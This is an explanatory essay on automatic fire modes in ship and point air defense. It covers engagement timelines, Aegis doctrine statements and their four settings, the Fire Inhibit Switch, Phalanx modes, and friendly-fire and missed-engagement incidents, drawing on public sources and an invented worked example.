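# Automatic engagement modes in ship and point air defense: who switches them on, for how long, and what has gone wrong

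## Why would a commander authorize fire before a threat appears?

Air defense systems find, track and destroy aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones before they reach a ship, base or town. Usually a person approves each shot. Some systems also have an automatic mode, in which the weapon fires at any target that meets set conditions unless a person stops it. A commander who switches this mode on authorizes fire before seeing the target, which is called pre-authorization. Navies and armies have relied on it for decades, mainly in point defense, the protection of one ship or a small area against weapons about to hit it.

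At sea, commanders authorize fire in advance mainly because of antiship missiles. *Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helps the US Navy design its air defenses, counts the Japanese kamikaze aircraft off Okinawa, guided by their young pilots, as the first such missiles the Navy had faced in a major battle. In October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of automation in 28 air defense systems, Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, was developed amid the alarm that followed.

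### An engagement, step by step

Every engagement begins when a radar picks up an echo or a passive receiver picks up the radar signals of an approaching aircraft. The computer then joins successive measurements of the object into a track. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, describes a track as all the information the combat system has about the object: its position, speed, direction, type and, where the evidence allows, whether it is friend or foe. Each track should match one physical object, but the software can mishandle two aircraft flying close together, and echoes from rain, waves or land can produce a track with nothing behind it.

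Next, the crew and the computer try to identify the object. They weigh its speed, course and radar emissions, and they may try IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange in which a friendly aircraft answers an electronic challenge. Silence proves little, because neither an enemy nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will answer. If they decide to engage, they choose a weapon, calculate an intercept point and fire. If the sensors then show that the target is still flying, the ship fires again.

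The Federation of American Scientists' *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a course text on naval weapons, describes one such engagement from the viewpoint of the tactical action officer (TAO), the watch officer who fights the ship on the captain's behalf. At two in the morning, on a cruiser 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast, the TAO is in the combat information center (CIC), the room from which a warship's sensors and weapons are run. A receiver picks up a radar emission and matches it to an attack aircraft that can carry antiship missiles. One radar finds a faint echo, and another adds altitude, course and speed. The TAO waits until the aircraft's radar stops searching and locks onto a single target, a sign that a launch is near. The TAO then judges under the rules of engagement that this shows hostile intent, and selects and releases a missile.

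In that story, a person judges intent, chooses the weapon and gives the order to fire, and the process from track to launch takes minutes. With an automatic mode, officers make most of these decisions beforehand. They set conditions in the computer for what counts as hostile and which weapon to use against it, and the weapon fires when a track meets those conditions. Much of the knowledge they need is available early. Bath notes that a crew generally knows who the likely enemy is, what weapons that enemy has and roughly how an attack would come, and that today's combat systems hold this knowledge as "doctrine", a set of rules for responding to sensor information.

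In standard usage, a person is in the loop if they must act before each shot, and on the loop if they can only stop a shot that the system will otherwise take. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes US policy in much the same way, with an in-the-loop weapon engaging only targets that an operator has selected and an on-the-loop weapon operating under a person who can monitor and halt it. Bode and Watts also count operators as on the loop when the weapon must wait for their approval, so long as the computer picked the target. They argue that at machine speed such approval can shrink into a brief veto. That warning is fair, but their definition obscures whether the weapon will fire if nobody acts. Of the four engagement settings in Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, only the most automated will fire without further human action.

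### Eighty-two seconds, or twenty-five

The TAO in the course text had time because the aircraft flew high enough for radar to detect it from far away. Phillips describes a faster attack, in which a missile launched from 100 nautical miles away travels at three times the speed of sound and arrives in about three minutes. Every step from the first radar track to a possible second shot has to happen in that time.

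A missile that skims the sea gives much less warning. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. From a height h the horizon lies at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the radius of the Earth. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly, and engineers allow for this by taking R as 4/3 of its true value, a convention that RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* sets out. With heights in meters and distance in kilometers, the rule becomes:

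distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

For a radar 16 m above the water and a missile at 4 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 km. A taller mast helps only somewhat. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* (2026) gives 31.8 km for a radar at 30 m and a missile at 5 m. Some weather carries radar waves farther, but captains can't count on it.

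Unless an aircraft or another ship sees the attacker earlier and passes on the track, the whole engagement takes place within the last 25 km, so the range of the ship's own missiles hardly matters. *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs* (Smith, 2010), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis built on unclassified data, lists three layers of weapons on a typical American destroyer: a long-range missile (167 km), a shorter-range missile (18.5 km), and the Phalanx gun (1.5 km).

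The time a person has to decide depends on the missile's speed. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives 15 seconds as the typical time for a manual engagement decision. The table applies this figure to a missile flying just below the speed of sound and one flying at about three times that speed.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from radar horizon to impact | 82 s | 25 s |
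| Distance left after a 15-second decision | 20 km | 10 km |
| Time left when the missile is 1.5 km away | 5 s | 1.5 s |

Prengaman and colleagues, who helped design the self-defense system for American carriers and amphibious ships, considered a harsher example in which a missile appears over the horizon about 10 nautical miles away and covers half a nautical mile each second, giving the ship 20 seconds to respond. If a decision takes 15 seconds, the missile is 2.5 nautical miles away and only five seconds remain. They concluded that a process with a person in the loop "cannot be used in this case".

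That conclusion holds for that case but not for every threat. Against a single subsonic missile, a crew that sees it at the horizon can spend 15 seconds deciding and still have more than a minute to shoot. A slow drone allows even more time. Once a missile is so close that only the gun can engage it, the crew has no time to decide at either speed, although they may have had plenty of time earlier. The crew of the destroyer USS Carney, fighting in the Red Sea in 2023, reported decision times of seconds.

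Delay also reduces the number of shots a ship can take. Suppose the defending missile flies at Mach 3.5, Smith's figure for the shorter-range one, or roughly 1,190 m/s near sea level, and the ship needs 5 seconds to form a track and launch, then 3 seconds after each intercept to see whether it must fire again. Against the 1,000 m/s attacker, an automatic system gets two shots, meeting it at about 10.7 km and again at about 4.2 km. With the 15-second decision added, the ship gets one shot, at about 2.6 km, before the gun takes over. The 5 and 3 seconds are round numbers for illustration, and a real missile needs time to accelerate, but losing a shot is a typical effect of delay when the whole engagement lasts 25 seconds.

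Attackers usually try to send several missiles at once. Suppose four arrive together and one officer must rule on each in turn, taking 15 seconds apiece. At 300 m/s, the fourth decision comes a minute after detection, when the missile is under 7 km away. A sixth missile would hit before the officer had ruled on it. At 1,000 m/s, the officer has time to rule on only one of the four. Splitting the time evenly is no better, since each missile would get about 20 seconds at the lower speed and 6 at the higher. The radar can track far more missiles than the officer can rule on. *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), a public U.S. Navy fact file, lists a capacity of more than 100 tracks for Aegis. Phillips expected a group of ships under attack to run several dozen engagements at once.

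Larger raids are also more dangerous because one hit can disable a ship, so the defense has to stop every missile. Prengaman and colleagues express this in two formulas. If one shot succeeds with probability Pe, then M shots at the same missile stop it with probability Pdef = 1 − (1 − Pe)^M, and the chance of stopping all N missiles is Pdef^N. If each shot works 80 percent of the time, a ship facing four missiles has a 41 percent chance of escaping untouched with one shot per missile and an 85 percent chance with two. Both figures assume that the ship can engage all four in parallel, which a crew deciding one at a time cannot do. The designers typically wanted a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each missile, which takes about three engagements with realistic weapons, using missiles, guns or decoys.

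The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons also allowed automatic fire on two grounds, speed and numbers. It let human-supervised weapons select and engage targets other than people to defend crewed ships and installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack is one with more simultaneous threats than the crew can handle one by one. The department replaced that directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2023, and a presidential memorandum ordered a further update in June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

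### The wrong target

A commander who leaves the automatic mode off may lose the ship, but leaving it on may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, or civilians in an airliner, without anyone having decided to shoot down that particular aircraft. Prengaman and colleagues, who argued for automation, stated plainly that faster reaction brings the chance of a false engagement "with little or no time for intervention".

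The designers distinguish two kinds of error. The first is acting on a track with no real threat behind it. During sea trials in 1997, a layer of air trapped the ship's radar waves along the surface and brought back echoes from several hundred miles away, which appeared as a dense scatter of false detections close by. Firing at a false detection wastes a missile and reduces the crew's confidence, and the designers warned that a captain who has seen it happen may refuse to use the automatic modes at all. The second error is firing at a real aircraft that belongs to one's own side or an ally. Near a coast, where other traffic is dense, this error is harder to prevent than the first, because the system has to identify the aircraft as well as filter out false echoes.

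Waiting would help with identification. As Bath explains, an approaching target yields more measurements, which improve the estimates of its position, type and identity. But the evidence is best when the ship has the least time left to act on it, so a commander has to choose how long to wait. Automatic fire allows a longer wait, since a computer can gather evidence for another ten seconds after a crew would have had to start deciding. The same speed also allows the ship to fire earlier, on worse evidence. The conditions that officers enter determine which happens.

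The self-defense system on carriers and amphibious ships makes that choice explicit. Its designers set a tolerable error rate for each action according to the harm a mistake would do. A false alert to the operators may occur once in 24 hours. A false recommendation to fire, which a person can still refuse, may occur once in x hours, a false automatic burst from the close-in gun once in 10x hours, and a false automatic missile launch once in 100x hours. Officers can also select a "Sensitive" response instead of "Normal", which makes the system fire sooner and on weaker evidence, with slightly more mistakes. These rates apply to false tracks, so keeping them low does not ensure that the system won't fire on friendly forces.

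The value of x is classified, and most useful details about automatic fire are secret too, because an enemy who learned the speed, height or distance at which a weapon fires by itself could plan an attack around it. This secrecy extends to the systems with the fullest public record, which are Aegis, Phalanx, its missile-armed relative SeaRAM, and Iron Dome, Israel's land-based defense against rockets. Official descriptions tend to be general. Watermolen (2025) reports in *The shield of the fleet*, a US Navy article, that Aegis compresses an engagement into seconds and that operators select the weapon, but does not mention a mode in which they don't have to. Manufacturers' accounts are also inconsistent. Bode and Watts cite testimony to a House of Lords committee that defense companies emphasize autonomy when selling a product and downplay it before international bodies. Bode and Watts also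 found more about what operators did in cases where a system had shot down the wrong aircraft than in ordinary service. The public record is therefore weighted toward failures, and it cannot show how often crews have used automatic modes without incident.

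## How does an Aegis doctrine statement turn a captain's order into automatic fire?

On an Aegis ship, the conditions for firing go into a computer named Command and Decision (C&D). In the Navy's previous system, one computer held the picture of all the tracks around the ship and also ran some fairly simple software for testing options. In Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*, the naval historian Norman Friedman explains that Aegis uses one computer to keep the picture and C&D to apply rules to it. The crew controls those rules from on board. Some are modest, such as a filter that stops slow-flying seabirds from swamping the tracking computer, but others can launch missiles.

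### What a statement contains

An Aegis ship's doctrine is a set of rules called doctrine statements. Elsewhere in the military, "doctrine" means an accepted way of fighting. Montgomery (2019), in the Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine*, describes the statements as "if-then" rules that an operator enters at a console. If a track has certain characteristics, the computer takes a certain action.

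Montgomery takes a list of those characteristics from a 1987 engineering article by John Gersh. A statement can refer to a track's position (range, bearing and altitude) and motion (course, speed, whether it is approaching or moving away, and how close to the ship it will pass). It can also refer to the track's assigned identity, its response to an IFF challenge, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. The list is nearly forty years old, and later versions of Aegis may accept more conditions.

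Only some doctrine statements control weapons. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003), a Navy lieutenant's thesis, describes five kinds of doctrine. IFF doctrine automatically challenges aircraft within ranges and bearings that the crew sets. Identification doctrine identifies any track that matches a pattern of altitude, speed and course, and crews typically use it to pick out airliners, which fly predictably. Drop-track doctrine removes probable clutter before it reaches the crew's screens. The other two kinds, Auto-SM and Auto-Special, control missiles.

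The reply to an IFF challenge helps determine a track's identity, and that identity may then determine whether a missile rule applies, so an early mistake can affect later rules. Clearing away clutter is also risky. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer captain describes false returns that look like something racing toward the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. The captain warned that watch teams grow so used to discarding these returns that they could discard a missile. A badly written drop-track rule could also discard a missile without anyone noticing.

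Crews begin writing their doctrine statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the weapons they expect to face, and the captain approves them. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. Montgomery adds that crews should update the statements whenever the ship moves to a new region. Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that the captain of USS Carney praised a network of technicians ashore who supported the ship's use of Aegis in the Red Sea.

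US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system in 2003 had a different arrangement. They could choose among a handful of operating modes, but the designers had written the rules inside those modes years earlier. In *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, the defense analyst Paul Scharre concludes that Aegis automation reflects the captain's intentions, while Patriot's reflected those of its designers and testers. That is a fair account of who writes the rules, but a captain may still be unable to foresee everything the rules will do.

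Two official technical documents confirm the mechanism, but neither gives the details of a working statement. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for technical manuals, refers to a "doctrine management function" through which people enter rules by hand to adjust and select the combat system's automatic reactions to threats. *Next Generation Combat Systems* (Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues, 2005), a presentation from the Johns Hopkins laboratory, uses the phrase "automated doctrine" for the Aegis version.

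### Four settings

Aegis has four settings for engaging targets. Scharre learned about them from Captain Pete Galluch, who at the time ran the Navy's Aegis training center at Dahlgren, Virginia.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Keeps the track and carries out the crew's orders | Direct the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Complete the engagement, decide and fire |
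| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the engagement and fires | Nothing, though a person can stop it |

A firing solution is the set of calculations that a missile needs to intercept its target. "SM" stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air defense weapon. Under Auto SM, the missile does not fire by itself, despite the name.

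Calfee independently supports the distinction between the two most automated settings. Depending on how the crew has specified it, weapons doctrine either brings the missile system to the point of firing and waits for someone to push the button, or completes the engagement. The description of Semi-Auto comes from Scharre's book. FAS's course-text chapter *Command, Control, and Communication* lists three ways of operating a naval combat direction system for students to learn: automatic, semi-automatic and manual. The Aegis scheme is more detailed, and its most useful distinction is between two settings that both have "Auto" in their names.

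David Larter, who joined the cruiser USS Normandy in 2002 as an 18-year-old sailor, puts it more bluntly in Defense News' *Alien and the Operators*: in Auto-Special mode, the ship shoots down any aircraft or missile that the system has identified as a threat until it runs out of missiles. Larter calls this an oversimplification. It mainly omits the doctrine statement, which limits Auto-Special to tracks that meet its conditions. The same ship can have one statement that uses Auto SM against aircraft and another that uses Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. An outsider who hears that a ship is "in Auto-Special" therefore learns little without knowing which tracks the setting covers.

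### An invented statement and three tracks

The doctrine statements that ships actually use are secret. In Military Times' *What the Navy is learning from its fight in the Red Sea* (2024), a commentator on the fighting says they have "no idea what specific doctrine our ships are using". That remark was about firing practice in general, which is less sensitive than the conditions in the computer. The statement below and all its numbers are invented, but it uses only the kinds of condition that Montgomery lists.

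> If an air track has any identity other than friendly or neutral, and its course will bring it within 3 km of the ship, and its speed is at least 130 m/s, and its altitude is below 1,000 m, and its range is 25 km or less, then engage it in Auto-Special.

A crew might include unknown tracks in the statement because it may not identify a missile as hostile in time. It might set the minimum speed at about 250 knots because that is low enough to include slower cruise missiles and the faster drones. The range is roughly the distance at which a sea-skimming missile comes over the radar horizon.

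Suppose the crew has activated the statement and three objects come within 25 km of the ship. The first is an antiship missile. The second is an airliner that took off from a coastal airport 45 km from the ship and is still climbing. The third is a friendly fighter returning to its carrier at low altitude, and its IFF equipment has failed.

| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
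| Not friendly or neutral | Unknown: met | Neutral: **not met** | Unknown: met |
| Will pass within 3 km | Met | Met | Met |
| At least 130 m/s | 300 m/s: met | 140 m/s: met | 175 m/s: met |
| Below 1,000 m | 4 m: met | 2,000 m: **not met** | 250 m: met |
| Within 25 km | Met | Met | Met |
| Result | Ship fires | Ship holds fire | Ship fires |

The crew wrote the statement for threats like the missile, which meets every condition as soon as the radar has a firm track. The ship can fire while the missile is still more than 20 km away.

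The airliner's identification and altitude both protect it. Its transponder answers the ship's challenge, and identification doctrine can then label it neutral because it flies like an airliner. If the transponder failed and the airliner were labeled "unknown", it would still be too high for the statement to apply. But a ship much closer to the airport would encounter the same aircraft lower in its climb, where only the neutral label would protect it.

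The fighter's only protection is being identified as friendly, and that identification has failed. The rest of the computer's record is correct. The aircraft is low, fairly fast, close and heading for the ship, because the ship lies between it and the carrier. More precise radar measurements would not help. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, exists to separate friendly military aircraft from everyone else, and under this doctrine statement a missing reply leaves the fighter in the same class as an attacker.

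Even rare cases like this matter. Suppose a carrier recovers 100 aircraft a day and one flight in a thousand returns without a correct identity. If the statement stayed active the whole time, a fighter like this one could approach the ship about once every ten days.

The crew has time to prevent the mistake. By the horizon formula, a radar 16 m above the water can detect an aircraft flying at 250 m from about 82 km away, and the fighter takes more than five minutes to fly from there to the 25 km line. The missile first appears at 25 km, so it has no earlier track. A person who had watched both could easily tell them apart. But the invented statement tests only a track's current state, and nothing in Montgomery's list refers to where a track came from. In Calfee's simulation of a cruiser's crew, the simulated officers judge an aircraft partly by its point of origin, its radar emissions and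 its response to radio warnings. A weapons statement limited to Montgomery's conditions can use that evidence only after a person or another rule has used it to assign the track an identity.

Five minutes may also be too little in a crowded sky. The former destroyer captain in Ziezulewicz's article gives an example similar to the invented one. The captain would first think of a friendly F/A-18 on seeing an unknown track at 10,000 feet and 340 knots heading for the carrier. In the Red Sea, though, an attacking drone might appear at the same bearing and range but somewhat lower, and people or radar systems sometimes "swap tracks". The fighter could then be labeled hostile and the drone friendly. Crews train to select the track, look again and repeat the IFF challenge. The former captain called this hard with a couple of aircraft and really hard with fifteen.

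A wrong identity can also come from outside the ship. Ships and aircraft share tracks over a data network called Link 16, and the same officer said that someone can force an identity onto a track there "regardless of somebody disagreeing with it or not". A correct entry could keep the ship from firing on the fighter in this example, but a wrong one could make the fighter a target or keep a real missile from matching the statement.

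Tension also makes the label less reliable. Calfee's simulated officers add up the evidence about an aircraft into a score, and the score they need before calling it hostile falls from 600 to 500 to 450 as the threat level rises. An aircraft with a score of 460 counts as neutral at the lowest threat level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. Calfee built these thresholds for a simulation, so they can't be used to predict precisely how real crews would behave. They do illustrate how an aircraft can become a target without changing its behavior, and this would happen when a captain is most likely to have automatic fire switched on.

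Each obvious fix to the invented statement could let an attacker through. The crew could restrict it to tracks already labeled hostile, but then an unlabeled missile would get through. They could raise the minimum speed to 200 m/s, which would spare this fighter but not a faster one, and would also exempt slower attackers. They could exclude the bearings friendly aircraft return on, but an enemy who learned of the gap could use it.

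The best fix is probably to split the statement in two, as Scharre's example of aircraft and cruise missiles suggests. Auto-Special could apply only to tracks below 50 m that move at 250 m/s or more, and Auto SM could cover everything else in the original statement. Aegis would still fire automatically at the missile, but for the fighter it would only prepare the engagement, and an officer would decide whether to fire. If the officer took 15 seconds, the fighter would fly only 2.6 km. The drawback is that engaging slower or higher missiles would also have to wait for the officer's decision.

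### Packages and the single button

A ship carries many doctrine statements, and a crew under attack has no time to go through them one by one. Galluch told Scharre that the crew can activate statements individually, in groups or all together, and that the groups fall into two broad categories. Non-saturation doctrine is for when people have time to examine each threat. Saturation doctrine is for saturation attacks and includes Auto-Special, which is used in what Galluch described as a "kill or be killed" situation.

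Galluch wanted both because manual control works well against one or two missiles, he said, but a watch team has only ten or twelve people. The team can miss a missile if several cruise missiles arrive from different directions while it is controlling fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter. He would have grouped his statements beforehand so that one button activated them all in that situation. Activation takes seconds if the crew has already built and tested the statements.

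The captain's order therefore becomes automatic fire in two steps, which may be months apart. First, the captain and crew decide what the captain would want shot, and the crew writes it down. Later, someone presses the button to activate those instructions, and from then on C&D compares every track with them. Pressing the button doesn't select a target, and the instructions are applied to aircraft and missiles that nobody had seen when the crew wrote them.

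Packages also make the rules easier to check. Ten statements that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, far more than a crew could examine. If the crew expects to use only three or four packages, it can study each in detail. Galluch said his crews looked at how the statements in a package overlapped and what their combined effect would be.

Overlapping statements can cause difficulty. If the crew has made the repair, Auto SM applies to the fighter. But if a raid begins and someone activates a saturation package that contains the original, broader statement, the fighter meets the conditions for both Auto SM and Auto-Special, and its safety depends on which one prevails. According to Montgomery, Aegis operators distrust the most automated setting partly because they do not understand how statements interact. The paper mentions interviews with operators but cites only one officer by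 name on this point, a former air defense instructor at the Navy's surface warfare school, so it can't show how widespread the confusion is.

Schmid and colleagues, engineers at Johns Hopkins, saw the same problem from the design side. They wrote that the question "what will the system do if I leave it alone" is not trivial to answer, and they expected it to get harder as automation grew. They wanted future crews to be able to change rules in the field, with tools to check the new rules first, and they proposed leaving the more complex settings to engineers on shore. Writing the rules gives a captain more control than inheriting them only if the captain can predict what the rules will do together.

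### The key at Dahlgren

Even a fully activated Auto-Special statement cannot launch a missile while the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware switch with a key, is off. When the key is inserted but not turned, a red light shows and the weapons cannot fire because, Galluch said, there is "no voltage that can be applied to light the wick". The tactical action officer turns the key to the right to make the weapons live, which changes the light to green. Removing the key disables them again. The crew can therefore leave the switch on red and test its statements against real air traffic without risking a launch.

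Scharre writes that the switch controls all the ship's weapons, while Montgomery mentions only the vertical launchers that hold the missiles. The difference does not matter for Auto-Special, since both accounts include the missiles.

Scharre watched the switch in use at Dahlgren, where Galluch played the captain and Aegis-qualified sailors sat at the same consoles they would use at sea. The targets and missiles were simulated. The Navy did not let Scharre record the exact commands but let him describe what happened.

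The team began in Manual. When a track appeared, Galluch ordered the sailors to target it, and three of them worked through the firing solution, reporting each step. Galluch then ordered the tactical action officer to turn the key to green and gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. Scharre timed the whole sequence at well under a minute. The officer turned the key back to red as soon as the missile launched.

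With Semi-Auto doctrine active, the computer produced part of the firing solution, and the time to fire fell by more than half. The team repeated the exercise in Auto SM, but Scharre does not give the time to fire in that mode. They again switched to green for the shot and back to red before the next demonstration.

For Auto-Special, the team activated the doctrine with the key still on red. A simulated threat appeared on the screen, and nothing happened until Galluch ordered the key to green. Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before a sailor reported missiles away, and the officer turned the key back to red. In a last Auto-Special run, the team let the computer fire, then pressed a button to abort the simulated missile, which disappeared from the display a few seconds later, destroyed in flight.

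An officer had a hand on the key throughout, which surprised Scharre, who had expected the crew to sit back and let the machine work. Scharre took this as evidence that the sailors respected the automation but didn't trust it. This was a demonstration for a visitor, with one simulated target at a time and a crew that knew what was coming. It is good evidence of the procedure the Navy teaches, but not of what a tired crew would do with the key during a raid.

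The times are also not directly comparable, because they start at different points. The Manual time includes the work of preparing the shot. The Auto-Special time starts only when the key is turned, by which point the track is already on the screen and the computer may have finished its calculations. Suppose a Manual shot takes 45 seconds, a Semi-Auto shot 20 and an Auto-Special shot 4. Against a missile that appears at 25 km and flies at 1,000 m/s, the Manual shot comes too late, the Semi-Auto shot leaves when the missile is 5 km away, and the Auto-Special shot leaves when it is 21 km away. But if the officer first takes 15 seconds to decide whether to turn the key, the Auto-Special shot leaves when the missile is 6 km away, only 1 km farther out than with Semi-Auto.

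To get the full speed of Auto-Special, the crew has to leave the key on green before the missile appears. At Dahlgren the officer turned the key after seeing the track, and so remained in the loop even in the most automated setting. If the key had already been on green, the same setting and doctrine statement would have put the officer on the loop. Montgomery calls the switch a deliberate human break that in practice makes Aegis an in-the-loop system, which is accurate for a ship that keeps its key on red.

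Montgomery thinks the break may lead to deaths. The paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea, where the captain has set Aegis to require permission and kept the key off, as is usual in peacetime. Missiles arrive at three times the speed of sound. When the alarm sounds, the crew has under five seconds left and cannot save the ship. The story is only an illustration, but its timing is correct for a missile that appears late. Galluch told Scharre that a crew can prepare its doctrine, leave it inactive and activate it within seconds if a fight looks likely. He expected to have warning of a fight, which Montgomery's fictional captain did not get.

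Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis, expects crews to rely more on the computer. Rich Calabrese, a director at the company, said in a 2021 interview with The War Zone, *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, that Aegis could in theory always have run "fully autonomously" and that crews choose how far to trust it. The software versions then current or on the way were Baseline 9, which lets a ship defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles at the same time, and Baseline 10, which adds a more sensitive radar and software to coordinate the ship's sensors. Calabrese said that newer algorithms could show operators probabilities, or the reasons behind a choice, so that operators could exercise "command by negation", in which the system goes ahead unless a person objects. He was speaking for the seller, but his claim is modest, since he concedes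 that engagements now move too fast for a person to approve each step.

In the invented example, the crew would have about 15 seconds to notice that the target was a friendly fighter and press the abort button. The ship fires from 25 km. A missile at Mach 3.5, closing on an aircraft that flies toward it at 175 m/s, would arrive in about 18 seconds, or a little longer once its acceleration is included, and the abort at Dahlgren took a few seconds to work.

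## What do Phalanx and SeaRAM do in automatic mode?

Phalanx can fire without any doctrine statements from the crew. Its radars, computer and gun share one six-ton mount. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, a ship needs to supply only clear deck space, room for a control console, course information, power and cooling water. This let the US Navy put Phalanx on supply ships as well as warships.

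According to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older Navy fact file, the mount automatically performs search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, tracking, firing, target destruction, kill assessment and cease-fire. One antenna inside the white dome searches the sky, and a second tracks a chosen target more precisely. The computer evaluates whether the target is a threat, swings the gun toward it and opens fire at up to 75 rounds a second. The second antenna also tracks the outgoing rounds, and the computer calculates how far they will miss and corrects the aim until the miss distance is zero. Naval Gazing reports an estimate that this technique, called closed-loop spotting, makes the gun about ten times as lethal.

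The distances below are Naval Gazing's, for the early gun. The times follow from the two missile speeds used earlier.

| Step | Distance from ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar detects the target | 5.5 km | 18 s | 5.5 s |
| Tracking radar acquires it | 4.2 km | 14 s | 4.2 s |
| Gun opens fire | 1.8 km | 6 s | 1.8 s |

Even the slower missile takes 12 seconds to get from the first line of the table to the last, and a typical manual decision takes 15. A crew that relied on the gun's own radar would therefore not decide before the gun needed to start firing.

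The gun opens fire while the target is still beyond its effective range. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 m and a muzzle velocity of 1,113 m/s. If the rounds kept that speed, the first would meet a 300 m/s missile after 1.3 seconds, about 1.4 km from the ship. The Navy's original specification required the gun to stop missiles at least 230 yards (210 m) away, because debris and burning fuel from a wrecked missile can still hit the ship. The gun therefore has about four seconds to make useful hits on a 300 m/s missile, and less than one second for a 1,000 m/s missile.

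These figures are approximate, and the official range is secret. According to NavWeaps, the 1988 model ranks the first six threats at about 9.1 km and engages at 3.6 km, twice the distance Naval Gazing gives, though "engages" may refer to a step before firing. In 2024, a Phalanx on USS Gravely destroyed a Houthi missile within a nautical mile (1.85 km) of the ship (Ziezulewicz, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday*, 2024).

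### What counts as a target

The Navy has published only an outline of the tests the gun's computer applies. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a chapter from an old Navy training manual, says that the gun automatically engages both antiship missiles and "high-speed, low-level aircraft" that get past the ship's other defenses.

Popular descriptions of Phalanx give more detail but cite no Navy document for it. They say the computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether it is heading for the ship or could still turn and hit it, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum. Operators can reportedly adjust both speed limits, but only within bounds the designers set.

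Incidents in service fit that list fairly well. Naval Gazing says the first model's radar could register the motion of a helicopter's blades as the motion of the helicopter itself, and so greatly overestimate how fast it was approaching. That error would matter most if the gun selected targets partly by speed. In 1991 the Phalanx on the battleship USS Missouri tracked Iraqi missiles that did not come close enough to trigger it, and later analysis found that it would have fired had they been a threat. But the list can't fully explain what Phalanx fires at, because a cloud of Missouri's chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar, set off the Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett.

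None of these tests identifies whose aircraft it is. The blog Naval Gazing states that Phalanx does not use IFF data, and the fact file lists only a search and track radar as its sensors. The blog is not an official source, but nothing in the Navy's public descriptions contradicts it. The mount, working alone, probably does not check IFF.

A working transponder would have saved the friendly fighter in the Aegis example, but it would not protect the same fighter from a Phalanx working alone, which treats a correct reply the same as silence. The fighter's safety would depend on its speed, course and distance from the ship. Distance matters most, since few friendly pilots fly straight at a warship from less than 2 km away. They sometimes do during exercises, and in 1996 a Japanese Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target.

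### Automatic, manual and stand-by

*Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, another old Navy training text, lists two air defense modes for the gun: antiair warfare (AAW) automatic and AAW manual. The crew can operate the gun from a local panel or a remote one in the CIC.

In AAW automatic mode, the computer picks the target, fires and judges the result. In AAW manual mode, the computer still searches, tracks and decides what is a threat, but it then shows a "recommend fire" signal and the operator fires the gun. The name "manual" is misleading to anyone who knows Aegis, where it means that people direct the engagement. AAW manual is closer to Aegis's Auto SM mode, in which the computer prepares the shot and a person releases it, and AAW automatic is closer to Auto-Special.

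In manual mode, a missile crosses much of the gun's short range while the operator responds. If the operator takes two seconds to respond to the signal, a 300 m/s missile covers 600 m, a third of the distance at which the gun should have opened fire. A 1,000 m/s missile hits the ship within those two seconds.

Captains have nonetheless had reason to prefer manual mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 of the crew. Stark's captain told reporters afterward that the ship normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. In the Navy's investigation, a rear admiral found that Phalanx stayed in "stand-by" throughout the attack and that nobody brought it into AAW manual (U.S. Navy, 2018), so the gun did not engage either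 missile. The sailor assigned to operate it had left the CIC about 20 minutes before the attack.

*Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes a manual override that lets the operator disengage a target in automatic mode. It does not describe a separate control for holding fire. If a friendly fighter flew toward the ship at 175 m/s, an alert operator would have about 21 seconds to intervene between the gun's first detection and its first round. The interval is 12 seconds for a subsonic missile, but the operator has no reason to stop the gun from firing at one.

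Scharre writes that the Fire Inhibit Switch on an Aegis ship controls all the ship's weapons. If he is right, the switch is a second way to stop Phalanx. If it covers only the missile launchers, Phalanx could still fire by itself while the captain leaves the switch on red.

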